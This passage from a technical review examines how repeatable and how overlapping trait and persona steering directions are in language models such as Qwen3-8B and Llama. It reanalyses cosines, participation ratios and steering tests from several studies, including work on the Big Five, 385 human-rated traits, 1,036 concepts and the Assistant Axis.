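Two random halves of the stories contain the same languages, genres and generator models, so comparing their vectors measures only the effect of sampling noise. Scherbakov and colleagues also left out one group of stories at a time and compared a vector from the remaining stories with one from the omitted group. The median cosine was about 0.95 when they omitted a language, 0.92 for a genre and 0.87 for a generator model. Classification performance barely dropped, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993 in every case.

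The generator comparison uses 500 stories per pole for each vector. With that many stories, vectors from random halves have a cosine similarity of 0.994, an angle of about 6 degrees, while vectors from two generators are about 30 degrees apart. Sampling noise therefore explains very little of the difference. The generators seem to portray the same concept differently, and more stories from each would not remove the gap between their vectors.

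This matters for closely related traits such as warmth and empathy, whose vectors have a cosine of 0.943 in Qwen3-8B. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that such traits are still distinguishable, because every concept's distance from its nearest neighbour is more than 2.4 times what extraction noise would produce. They estimated that noise by comparing vectors from random halves of the data. If they had compared vectors from the two generators instead, the two vectors for a typical concept would have differed more than the vectors for warmth and empathy do. A generator's tendencies may shift both traits' vectors in the same way, so warmth and empathy can still be distinct within one collection of stories. But comparing a warmth vector from one study with an empathy vector from another would be unreliable.

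The format of the text has a smaller effect. Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in five formats: as plain text, as a user's message, as an assistant's reply, and in two versions that first name both poles. Mean cosines between formats ranged from about 0.90 to 0.98, and they describe the vectors as almost identical. Because the stories are the same, none of the remaining difference is sampling noise. Ten axes account for 71–75% of the displacement across all concepts, compared with less than 1% if it were spread evenly over the space. They attribute the displacement to register, the style of speech that a format elicits. The vectors for verbosity and calibrated certainty move the most, while the one for comforting versus tormenting barely moves. Random error shrinks cosines between traits, but displacement along a few shared axes can raise some and lower others.

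The language results are harder to interpret. In Qwen3-8B, one can usually tell from the difference between the two stories of a pair whether they are in Mandarin (median AUROC 0.94 at layer 18). Yet the Mandarin offset is only 9–12% as long as the concept vector, so it could turn the vector by no more than about 7 degrees. The test with omitted languages suggests a larger effect, because a cosine of 0.95 requires an offset about a third as long as the vector. These two estimates are hard to reconcile, and the larger is the safer guide to how far a change of language can turn the vector.

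A direction might also repeat because it tracks vocabulary. In the English stories about admitting or hiding an error, "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 stories at one pole and in none at the other. Simple word statistics separate the poles of the English stories with a median AUROC of 0.986, so the activation vectors' high scores do not show that the vectors capture anything beyond word choice.

To test whether the directions depend on a few distinctive words, Scherbakov and colleagues took ten concepts, replaced the 30 most distinctive words of each pole with fillers such as "thing" and "place", and extracted the Qwen3-8B vectors again. At layer 21, eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The other two were lower, with "universalism" at 0.91 and "utilitarian push" at 0.78. Replacing 60 other words left every cosine at 0.98 or higher. Most of these directions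 therefore do not depend on the distinctive words, though the rest of each pole's vocabulary stayed in place and may still contribute.

### One trait, several characters

Geng and colleagues varied who showed the trait by prompting Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play fictional characters known for it, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for cunning. They found that a bare trait instruction often failed for harmful traits because the model would not act them out. For each trait, they used the five characters human raters placed highest and the five they placed lowest. Pairing the highest with the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest and so on produces up to five separate directions for one trait.

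Two directions for the same trait, built from different characters, correlate at a median of 0.595. Part of the disagreement must come from the characters themselves, since a direction built from Baelish probably also contains some of his manner of speaking. Part is sampling noise, because each character supplies at most 30 answers per pole. Geng and colleagues do not separate these two sources.

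Averaging over characters helps. When they compared one direction with the mean of the other four, the median correlation rose to 0.747. If each character pair adds an independent error, the average of m pairs has an agreement of

r_m = m r / (1 + (m − 1) r)

With r = 0.595, a second set of five character pairs should produce a direction whose cosine with the first set's direction is about 0.88. This estimate is probably too high, because all the characters faced the same ten scenarios, so any quirk of those scenarios affects all five directions.

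For comparison, Geng and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.003 between directions for different traits. This figure greatly understates the overlap because positive and negative correlations cancel.

Their other results show that directions for different traits overlap heavily. The 385 full trait directions have a participation ratio of only 5.16, which corresponds to a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.44. This conversion is approximate because Geng and colleagues did not first scale the vectors to equal length. Directions from a single character pair are noisier, which would reduce that cosine to about 0.30. A fairer comparison is therefore 0.595 within a trait against roughly 0.30 between traits. Directions for the same trait still agree more, and a permutation test by Geng and colleagues rules out chance, but the difference is far smaller than the one between 0.595 and 0.003.

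### Why steering cannot single out one direction

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that, when two extractions disagree, testing which vector steers the model cannot identify a unique direction. A steering vector's direction is identifiable if no other direction would produce the same model outputs.

Their argument concerns the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. For a small push along v, the logits o change approximately linearly:

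o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how strongly each logit responds to each coordinate of the residual stream. Suppose there is a nonzero vector v₀ that the later layers ignore, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and the vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect. So does v plus any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many equivalent directions.

If a residual stream had three coordinates and the third had no effect on later layers, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) would steer identically, although their cosine is about 0.2. The same problem affects comparisons between traits. If warmth were (1, 0, 0) and honesty (0, 1, 0), they would be orthogonal. Adding (0, 0, 1) to both would raise their cosine to 0.5, and adding it to one while subtracting it from the other would lower it to −0.5, but neither change would alter how the vectors affect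 the output. Steering results alone therefore cannot determine whether two traits have orthogonal directions.

The algebra is sound, but it applies to a real model only if that model has such ignored directions. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so the same v₀ would have to be ignored on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the ignored space from activations on 200 prompts. They find that the activations effectively fill about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and treat the rest as inert. But at most 200 dimensions can be found from 200 prompts. The estimate also measures where activations vary, and later layers may respond strongly to a push along a direction in which activations seldom vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not proved the link between the space the activations leave unfilled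 and the space the model ignores.

Their main experiment uses these two models and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they extracted v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts at a middle layer. They then added to v a random vector orthogonal to it, steered with the sum, and had pre-trained classifiers score the text. They used Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores) to compare these scores with those from v alone, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for the Llama model and 0.13 for the Qwen model.

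This is weak evidence that very different directions are equivalent. The random vectors had length one, while v kept its original length. If v were ten units long, the sum would have a cosine of 0.995 with v, and similar behaviour would be unsurprising. The sum also contains all of v, so the test shows only that a small addition has little effect. Results were less favourable in a test across different kinds of prompts, where d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores, but d already divides by the spread of the scores, so greater variance should not by itself produce a large d.

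A further test made the random vector as long as v and measured the logits directly. If the added vector were truly ignored, the logits would stay where they were. Instead, they moved by 54% to 105% as much as they had moved when v was first applied. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this shift is smaller than the one from replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v removes its effect as well as adding a new one. If the two effects are roughly perpendicular, the shift from replacing v should be

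√(effect of v² + effect of random vector²)

For formality in the Llama model, v shifts the logits by 119 and the added orthogonal vector shifts them by 64. The predicted combined shift is 135, and the measured shift is 137. The orthogonal vectors therefore appear to affect the logits about as much as any other random vector, with no sign in this comparison that they are inert.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with the axis along which the activations vary most. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the difference in trait scores was always below 0.27 standard deviations. This result is closer to the claim at issue because the vectors differ. It is persuasive only where both vectors move the trait well away from its unsteered level, since two ineffective vectors would also give similar scores.

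Better evidence comes from vectors that differ widely but have been shown to steer the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for the same traits using character descriptions, dialogue and narration. These vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, but all steered the model. The team also extracted vectors at checkpoints throughout the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The earliest usable vectors, from about 0.2% of the way through pretraining, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but early vectors still steered the finished chat model. Braun found that seven kinds of prompt gave distinct directions for the same behaviour, and that these directions steered about equally well.

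At cosines of 0.3 to 0.5, a component that the vectors share could still produce much of their effect. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain this way. It compared a vector built specifically for sycophancy with vectors for roles such as a sceptic. In both models, a Gemma and a Qwen, every role vector had an absolute cosine below 0.17 with the sycophancy vector, yet some reduced sycophancy about as well as that vector did. A sceptic may disagree with users for unrelated reasons, so the role vector need not be another version of the sycophancy direction. But a researcher who saw only the drop in sycophancy could not tell which vector had caused it.

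Conversely, one vector can have several possible meanings. Gao and colleagues point out that if a model has more concept directions than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same difference vector. We could not tell from even a perfectly repeatable trait vector which mixture produced it.

A successful steering test therefore shows that a vector influences a trait, but not that the model stores the trait along that vector or that no other vector would work as well. Such a test can't justify calling a vector "the" sycophancy direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this limitation doesn't affect the practical use of steering.

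Their argument does not make extraction arbitrary either, because a difference in means is computed from activations and has a definite value once the researcher fixes the model, layer, texts and contrast. Agreement of 0.994 between halves of the story collection shows that researchers can estimate that value precisely. Readings can also distinguish vectors that have the same steering effect. In the three-coordinate example, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) affect the output identically, but projecting an activation onto them gives different readings whenever its third coordinate is not zero. One vector may track the trait across real text much better than the other.

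## How trait directions are arranged, from five traits to a thousand

Researchers have measured the cosines between trait directions for sets of five to more than a thousand traits. For the Big Five, they have reported both near-orthogonality and strong overlap. In each of the two largest surveys, a handful of shared axes account for more than half of the total squared length of the directions.

### The Big Five

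Feng and colleagues describe their ten vectors for the poles of the Big Five, all from a single layer, as "approximately orthogonal". This can be true only of the 40 pairs, out of 45, whose poles come from different dimensions, because opposite poles such as "outgoing" and "solitary" have strongly negative cosines. Those negative cosines are reassuring, since they extracted each pole separately and the method could have produced two unrelated vectors. Some of the 40 pairs overlap too. For example, "nervous" and "careless" have a positive cosine, which Feng and colleagues attribute to texts in which anxious people are also inattentive or clumsy.

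A NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, compares three sets of traits across three model families. The Big Five and the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI, a popular questionnaire that sorts people along four dichotomies) have effective ranks of 97–99%, while an ad hoc collection of traits has 85%. The paper concludes that independence depends mainly on the design of the trait framework and much less on the model.

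Effective rank is easier to judge when converted into cosines. If every pair among five directions has the same cosine, an effective rank of 99% under the entropy formula corresponds to a cosine of 0.07, and 97% to 0.13. The cosines would be even smaller if the paper's figure were a participation ratio. Under either formula, these Big Five directions are close to orthogonal.

The 85% for the ad hoc collection is harder to interpret, because effective rank falls as a set grows, even if the cosines between traits stay the same. A score of 85% corresponds to cosines of about 0.3 among five traits, 0.17 among 20, and 0.12 among 50. The last figure is no larger than the cosines that give five traits a score of 97%, so a large ad hoc set could be as close to orthogonal, pair by pair, as the Big Five. To support the conclusion about framework design, the comparison would need sets of similar size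 or a measure that does not depend on size.

*Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports a mean cosine between Big Five vectors of about 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in Gemma-3-27B, and calls the vectors weakly correlated on average. The mean is poor evidence for this because positive and negative cosines cancel. If all five vectors lay on a single axis from good to bad, with one pointing the opposite way from the other four, the mean would still be only 0.2. The pattern of cosines across trait pairs is more informative. It is similar in all four models, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 between them, and it would not repeat if the true cosines were all zero and the measured ones were noise. Some of the overlap must therefore be systematic, although it may be small and may come from extraction text that the models share.

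Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, reach a very different conclusion about the same five traits. They started from Big5-Chat, a dataset of texts labelled high or low on each trait. At each layer they recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text, standardised the activations, and subtracted the low average from the high one. They then scaled each layer's vector to length one and added the layers together, using learned weights that favour the layers where high and low texts separate best. The cosines between the resulting directions are:

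| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.55 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.04 | −0.41 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | | | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Neuroticism | | | | −0.48 |

Bhandari and colleagues call the directions "neither orthogonal nor independent", but the mean of these ten cosines is 0.01, even lower than the means in *Persona Non Grata*. The mean is this low because six positive values almost exactly cancel four negative ones, all of which involve neuroticism. Reversing neuroticism, so that emotional stability counts as positive, makes all ten cosines positive and raises the mean to 0.39. The root-mean-square (RMS) cosine is 0.42 with or without this reversal.

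The whole table has an effective rank of 73% and a participation ratio of 2.9, or 58% of the maximum of 5. Its largest eigenvalue is 2.6 out of a possible 5, so a single axis, running from the undesirable pole of every trait to the desirable one, accounts for 52% of the total squared length.

The individual cosines look plausible. The largest is between openness and extraversion, and Bhandari and colleagues note that psychologists find these traits correlated in people. The cosine between neuroticism and conscientiousness is negative. This agrees with the positive cosine Feng and colleagues find between their "nervous" (high neuroticism) and "careless" (low conscientiousness) vectors, although the two groups describe their results in opposite words.

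Bhandari and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence for shared structure, but it is weaker than it appears. In each of four models, three principal components explain 93–96% of the variance among the five directions. Standard PCA subtracts the average vector first, which leaves the five vectors spanning at most four dimensions. The baseline for comparison is therefore 75%, rather than 60% (three dimensions out of five), because three components would explain 75% of the variance even if the five directions were orthogonal and equally long.

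The same calculation on the cosines in the table, with every vector scaled to length one, gives shares of 50%, 27% and 16%, or 93% in total. Qwen-14B is the closest match among the four models, with 50%, 26% and 17%. The table isn't labeled with a model, and this match is weak evidence that it describes Qwen-14B rather than LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the study's main model. The evidence is weak because the directions in the PCA may differ in length.

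A follow-up paper, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026), reports "substantial geometric dependence" between Big Five directions in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-8B. It builds on the earlier paper's steering method, so it extends the earlier result to another model but does not independently replicate it.

### 385 traits and a human yardstick

Geng and colleagues compared how traits are arranged inside a model with how they are arranged in human judgements. Their human data come from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. The quiz has collected 77 million ratings from 3.4 million sessions. Geng and colleagues removed scales about physical appearance, demographics and occupation, and kept 414 traits and 2,000 characters.

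A trait's human profile is its list of average ratings across those 2,000 characters. The correlation between two profiles is high if the characters who score high on one trait also score high on the other. A table of these correlations shows which traits people think go together. The table is very stable. When Geng and colleagues split the quiz sessions into random halves and built a table from each, the two tables correlated at 0.998.

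The model's trait directions in this comparison come from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten scenarios per trait, and a second model rejected any that mentioned either pole of the trait or made one kind of response the obvious choice. Qwen then answered in character for each pole, and the difference in mean activations between the poles gave the trait direction. After filtering, 385 traits remained.

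The correlation of 0.765 between the two tables, called the Mantel statistic, is the ordinary correlation between two lists of 73,920 numbers, each with one number per pair of traits. The entries are not independent, because changing one trait's direction changes 384 of them. This makes a textbook significance test invalid, so Geng and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the trait labels. Squaring the statistic shows that the human table accounts for about 59% of the variation in the model's cosines.

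Synonyms could produce much of this agreement. If the list contains both "kind" and "nice", any sensible method will find them close together in both tables. To control for this, Geng and colleagues linked each pair of traits whose human correlation was at least 0.8 in absolute value and grouped the linked traits into clusters. When they dropped every pair inside a cluster, the statistic fell only to 0.708.

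This control also removes pairs that aren't synonyms. It dropped 15,297 within-cluster pairs, which 385 traits can produce only if at least one cluster has more than 80 members. A cluster that large must contain long chains of related traits, including many that nobody would confuse with each other. The remaining agreement of 0.708 is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model captures relations between distinct traits.

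The match also holds for most traits individually. Geng and colleagues correlated each trait's row in the human table with its row in the model's table, and the median correlation was 0.80. The empath–psychopath scale reached 0.92. The lowest correlations were for scales that barely apply to most characters, such as Coke–Pepsi at 0.10 and androgynous–gendered at −0.04.

Human ratings also determined which characters the model played for each trait, which creates a subtler problem. If raters consider the same characters warm and kind, the prompts for warmth and kindness will name the same characters, and that alone will make the two directions overlap. The model's table would then reflect human judgements introduced through the prompts.

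Geng and colleagues ran a control that bears on this. They extracted directions again using only the trait's name, or only the characters, and compared the methods on the 220 traits for which all of them worked:

| Prompt | Agreement with the human table | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Trait name only | 0.635 | 0.40 |
| Characters only | 0.707 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.775 | 0.60 |

Most of the agreement remains without any characters, so the character prompts did not create it. But prompts that give only characters, and never mention the trait, produce more agreement than prompts that give only trait names. Some of the extra agreement may come from human ratings that influenced the choice of characters. Some may also come from better role-play, since the model often refused to act out harmful traits when given only their names. The figure of 0.635 is the safer estimate of the model's own contribution.

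### Two axes, and a mean cosine of 0.003

Two axes account for most of the variance in the 385 directions. The first accounts for 37% and separates pairs such as knowledgeable–ignorant, precise–vague and deep–shallow. The second accounts for 22% and separates warm–cold, kind–cruel and cheerful–grumpy. No other axis reaches 10%. In 1968, psychologists found the same two dimensions, one intellectual and one social, in human judgements of trait words. That finding could not have influenced the extraction method, which builds each direction separately. The Mantel statistic for agreement with the human table was still 0.61 after Geng and colleagues removed the first axis from every direction, so the agreement does not depend on that axis alone.

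Yet the mean cosine among these directions is 0.003. The participation ratio of 5.16 gives a better measure of their overlap. For n vectors of length one, the relation between the participation ratio PR and the RMS cosine q rearranges to

q² = (n / PR − 1) / (n − 1)

With n = 385 and PR = 5.16, this becomes

q² = (74.6 − 1) / 384 ≈ 0.19

so q is about 0.44. Random directions in 3,584 dimensions would give 0.017. A typical pair of traits therefore overlaps about 26 times as much as chance would produce, at an angle of about 64 degrees, or 116 degrees if the cosine is negative.

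The figure is approximate, because the vectors differ in length and the formula measures them from the origin. Subtracting the average vector would change the figure little, because that vector is only 6.8% as long as a typical trait vector. For comparison, the average of 385 orthogonal vectors of equal length would be 5.1% as long as each one.

Positive and negative cosines cancel in the mean because the quiz lists some traits with the attractive pole first and others with it last. Geng and colleagues use the small mean only to rule out a common component that pushes every direction the same way. They note that a small mean does not show that the directions spread evenly through the space.

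A participation ratio of 5.16 does not mean that five dimensions are enough, either. The two leading axes almost fix the ratio by themselves. With shares of 0.37 and 0.22, it cannot exceed

1 / (0.37² + 0.22²) ≈ 5.4

however many dimensions the remaining 41% of the variance occupies. That remainder is in fact widely spread, and it takes 21 axes to reach 90% of the variance. A good picture of the set has two large shared axes and a long tail of smaller ones, in which traits that look alike on the large axes can still differ.

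### A thousand concepts

Scherbakov and colleagues found a similar shape in a much larger and quite different collection of 1,036 concepts. They drew up the list for AI safety, so it includes reward hacking, code correctness and styles of reasoning alongside personality traits. At layer 25 of Qwen3-8B, the concept vectors have a participation ratio of 10.3. Because they scaled the vectors to length one before the calculation, this converts to an RMS cosine of 0.31 without further assumptions. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, random vectors would have an RMS cosine of 0.016.

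Four axes, which Scherbakov and colleagues call modes, carry half of the squared length of the whole set. Six carry 64%, and 46 carry 90%. The researchers named the first six modes by looking at the concepts with the largest cosines to each one. The shares below are for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 22:

| Mode | Share of squared length | Concepts that lie close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 22.8% | Earning or breaking trust; collaboration or sabotage |
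| Order and boundaries | 12.6% | Protocols or improvisation; order or chaos |
| Authenticity | 10.0% | Authenticity or inauthenticity; revealing or masking preferences |
| Self-expansion | 6.2% | Seeking or avoiding influence; status-seeking or humility |
| Epistemic humility | 5.8% | Admitting uncertainty or feigning certainty |
| Traditionalism | 3.7% | Conformity or independence; following or breaking customs |

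The same six modes appear in the same order in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Scherbakov and colleagues matched them by checking whether the same concepts lie close to each mode, and found correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. The median concept has about two-thirds of its squared length in these six modes. The remaining third can distinguish it from concepts with a similar profile across the six modes.

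Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether the leading mode, called "valence", runs from bad to good, using text unrelated to their stories. They took 4,000 Amazon reviews and subtracted the average activation on one-star reviews from the average on five-star reviews. The resulting sentiment direction separates the two groups very well, with an AUROC of 0.978. Its cosine with the average of all the concept vectors, which lies close to the leading mode, is about 0.3.

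A cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, but it corresponds to only 9% of the squared length. The leading mode is therefore related to sentiment but is not the same as satisfaction with a product. Its closest concepts are about trust, collaboration and exploitation, so it may be nearer to moral approval, or to how well people treat each other. The AUROC of 0.978 does not help decide this, because it was measured for the direction built from the reviews, not for the mode.

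The collection has no clear boundaries between groups of concepts. In Qwen3-8B at layer 22, the nearest neighbours of warmth are empathy (0.943), emotional availability (0.887) and care (0.850), and the cosines continue downward without a gap. The median cosine between warmth and the other 1,035 concepts is 0.163. Sampling noise alone cannot explain the difference between the warmth and empathy vectors, but reading or steering one without the other is very hard at a cosine of 0.943, since 89% of the squared length of one vector lies along the other.

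An algorithm that groups each vector with its nearest neighbours found 25 families, and Scherbakov and colleagues named 15 of them. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine within a named family ranges from 0.76 for "cooperation & compromise" to 0.38 for "creativity & imagination", compared with about 0.07 in random sets of the same size. The families combine traits from different categories in the original list. "Getting it right", for example, contains conscientiousness and reliability together with correct code, valid syntax and passing tests. Steering a coding assistant towards conscientiousness as a personality trait may therefore also push it along a direction for correct output.

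The three models also agree across the whole table. Vectors from different models have different coordinates, so a cosine between them would be meaningless. Scherbakov and colleagues instead took each concept's cosines with the other 1,035 concepts in each model and compared those lists between models. The median rank correlation between two models is 0.987, and only one concept in ten falls below 0.967. Correlations are lowest for procedural concepts, such as "exact closed-form solution" at 0.868, and exceed 0.994 for dispositions such as active listening. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that researchers can study one of these models in place of the others for broad questions about which concepts lie near which.

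The agreement among the three models is strong evidence that the arrangement does not depend on the model, but all three were given the same two million stories, written by two generators. If the stories about empathy resemble the stories about warmth, any capable model will place the two concepts close together. The agreement therefore does not show how much of the arrangement comes from the models and how much from the generators. Giving each model stories from a different generator would be a harder test, particularly since changing the generator rotates a typical vector by about 30 degrees.

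The relations between concepts are also far more similar across models than the words associated with each concept. Scherbakov and colleagues passed each vector directly to the model's output layer and listed the 20 words it made most likely. For the same concept, the lists from two models shared only about one word on average.

### Which explanations fit the disagreement

RMS cosines put the surveys on a common scale. The conversion for the workshop paper assumes five directions with equal cosines.

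| Directions | Source | Reported figure | RMS cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* | Effective rank of 97–99% | 0.07–0.13 |
| Big Five | Bhandari and colleagues | All ten cosines | 0.42 |
| 385 traits | Geng and colleagues | Participation ratio of 5.16 | About 0.44 |
| 1,036 concepts | Scherbakov and colleagues | Participation ratio of 10.3 | 0.31 |

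Much of the apparent conflict between small and large sets disappears on this scale. Bhandari's five traits fill 58% of the available dimensions and Geng's 385 traits fill 1.3%, but a typical pair of traits overlaps about equally in both sets. Five traits drawn at random from Geng's set would fill about 57% of five dimensions on average. The remaining conflict is between two measurements of the Big Five, where the overlaps in one are at least three times as large as in the other.

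Trait directions can overlap strongly and still have mean cosines of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.09, because the choice of each trait's positive pole affects the signs of the cosines, and positive and negative values can cancel in the mean. That choice cannot explain the conflict over the Big Five, because it changes neither effective rank nor the RMS cosine.

Psychologists derived the Big Five through factor analysis, which reduces many correlated ratings to a few dimensions. Five traits chosen this way should overlap less than five picked at random. One pair fits this expectation in Scherbakov's families, where agreeableness belongs to "cooperation & compromise" and conscientiousness to "getting it right".

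Five typical trait directions from Geng's set cannot be mutually orthogonal. If five unit vectors are mutually orthogonal, their squared cosines with any single axis add up to at most 1, so the total for two perpendicular axes is at most 2. The five vectors can therefore have on average no more than 2/5, or 40%, of their squared length in the plane of those axes. Geng's directions have 59% in the plane of intellect and warmth. An orthogonal set of five would have to lie mostly outside that plane, unlike the other directions.

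The choice of traits affects the results for large sets too. Adding ten more synonyms for kindness to the list would enlarge the warmth axis even if the model stayed the same. This may be why Geng's largest axis, intellect, has no single counterpart among Scherbakov's six modes, although Scherbakov's valence mode resembles Geng's warmth axis. A participation ratio describes a particular list of traits in a particular model, and there is no agreed population of traits from which to draw a fair sample.

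But careful selection cannot be the whole explanation, because Bhandari and colleagues used the same five traits as the workshop paper and found an RMS cosine of 0.42.

Sampling error shrinks cosines, so severe noise could make overlapping traits look orthogonal. To reduce a true RMS cosine of 0.42 to 0.13, the agreement between two extractions of the same trait would have to be as low as about 0.31, and to reduce it to 0.07, about 0.17. Even Scherbakov's vectors, extracted from only eight stories per pole, agreed at 0.39 or better. Independent noise also cannot explain the high cosines, because it never raises a cosine on average. If anything, the large surveys underestimate overlap, except where two directions share error from common characters or scenarios.

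**Layers and coordinates.** Bhandari and colleagues add together directions from many layers, and this can move a cosine either way. Suppose that two traits have a cosine of c at every layer, that directions from different layers are orthogonal, and that the traits have layer weights w and u. Then

pooled cosine = c × Σwu / √(Σw² × Σu²)

The result is c if both traits use the same weights, and smaller if one trait relies mostly on early layers and the other on late ones.

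Pooling across layers raises the cosine between two trait directions if their shared part stays fixed while their distinctive parts change. Suppose each direction at each layer is the sum of a shared vector and a distinctive vector of equal length, and the distinctive vectors are orthogonal to the shared vector and to one another. The cosine at any one layer is then 0.5. Pooling L layers with equal weights raises it to L / (L + 1), because the shared vectors all point the same way and the distinctive ones do not. That is 0.67 for two layers and 0.91 for ten. A general desirability axis that persists through the model could therefore become prominent after pooling, even if the traits overlap only moderately at each layer.

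Standardising the activations could also raise or lower the cosines, because dividing each coordinate by its own spread changes the inner product. A table of plain cosines at single layers would show how much of the 0.42 comes from these two steps.

**Text.** A difference in text could account for the entire conflict. Suppose that a model has orthogonal directions a and b for two traits, but that texts high on either trait are also slightly high on the other. The extracted directions are then a + kb and b + ka, where k is the amount of spillover, and their cosine is

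2k / (1 + k²)

If texts about emotionally stable people also show extra agreeableness, at 0.22 times the extra stability (k = 0.22), and texts about agreeable people show extra stability in the same proportion, two orthogonal directions will appear to have a cosine of 0.42. That is as much overlap as a typical pair in Bhandari's table.

Such spillover is likely in all of these collections, but it should vary with how the researchers obtained the text. Feng and colleagues had a model write prompts and questions for one trait at a time. Bhandari and colleagues used an existing dataset, in which a text labelled as low in conscientiousness may well sound anxious too. Geng and colleagues used whole fictional characters, who have many traits at once. Shared vocabulary is one form of spillover, but probably not the main one for Scherbakov's vectors, because most of them moved little when the researchers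 masked the most distinctive words. However, the researchers measured how far each vector turned, not how the cosines between concepts changed, and a turn of 11 to 20 degrees is not negligible when warmth and empathy are only 19 degrees apart.

Whether spillover counts as an error depends on what the direction is for. A researcher who wants to change only warmth should try to remove it, but one studying how a model represents warm people might keep it, because warm people do tend to have other traits in common, and Geng's human table consists of such associations. Matched stories remove some spillover but not the part that belongs to a trait's meaning, and warmth and empathy remain at 0.943 even in those stories.

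## How persona directions relate to trait directions

A fictional character shows many traits at once, so a direction extracted from characters may represent more than one trait. *Personascope* defines a persona as the character a model speaks as, together with that character's goals, beliefs, values and traits. A model could represent a persona in three ways:

- **Separate direction:** the persona has a direction of its own, unrelated to those of its traits.
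- **Sum of traits:** a pirate is some boldness plus some rudeness and humour.
- **Context:** the persona changes how the model encodes each trait, so assertiveness points one way in a pirate and another way in a nurse.

Some algebra shows how to tell these accounts apart. Suppose a model plays a persona while showing a trait with strength x, and its activation is

h = m + p + xv

where m is the model's average activation, p is the persona's offset and v is the trait's direction. On the separate-direction account, p lies mostly outside the space that the trait directions span. On the sum-of-traits account, p = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, with one weight per trait. On the context account, v changes with the persona, which is compatible with either view of p.

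If a researcher extracts the trait while the model stays in one persona, the offset cancels:

(m + p + x₁v) − (m + p + x₀v) = (x₁ − x₀)v

Every persona should then yield the same trait direction, apart from noise, unless the context account is right.

### How 275 roles are arranged

Lu and colleagues mapped roles and traits separately in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model gave 1,200 answers for each of 275 roles, and a judge sorted the answers by how far the model took on the role. The model never mentions being an AI in "fully role-playing" answers, while in "somewhat role-playing" answers it still identifies as one but shows some of the role's attributes. For each role, they computed a separate vector for every category with at least ten answers, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. They then subtracted the mean vector and ran PCA at the middle layer.

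| Model | Components for 70% of the variance among roles | Components for 70% of the variance among 240 traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 7 |

If the role vectors were orthogonal and equally long, explaining 70% of their variance would take roughly 260 to 320 components. Roles therefore share a few large axes, as traits do.

The leading axis runs from fantastical characters, such as bard, ghost and leviathan, to roles close to an AI assistant's job, such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. Roles fall in much the same order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues found that the default assistant lies only 3% of the way in from one extreme of this axis, but at least 27% of the way in from the nearer extreme on each of the next nine axes.

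The later axes agree less across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second axis runs from collective beings (swarm, hive) to individuals (teenager, amateur), and the two models' axes have a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with Gemma's second axis are below 0.61.

The leading axis of the role vectors may partly result from how the answers were sorted. At least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen must have contributed both a "fully" and a "somewhat" vector, and these differ in whether the model calls itself an AI. But the trait vectors were made without this sorting, and their leading axis looks similar, running from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter.

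That trait axis also resembles the good-to-bad axes that other researchers found among the Big Five and among 1,036 concepts. Developers train assistants to have desirable traits, so it would be hard to use these lists to tell a direction for "like the assistant" from a direction for "desirable".

### The Assistant Axis and its traits

The Assistant Axis runs from the average fully played role to the default assistant. Its cosine with the leading role component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. A cosine of 0.71 means that about half of the axis's squared length lies along that component. Some of the rest probably reflects whether the model identifies as an AI, because some of the default answers were given under the prompt "You are a large language model", while the fully played roles exclude any answer that mentions being an AI.

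The leading component also does not always single out the assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the main models, the default assistant lies at neither end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend computing the Assistant Axis directly from the contrast.

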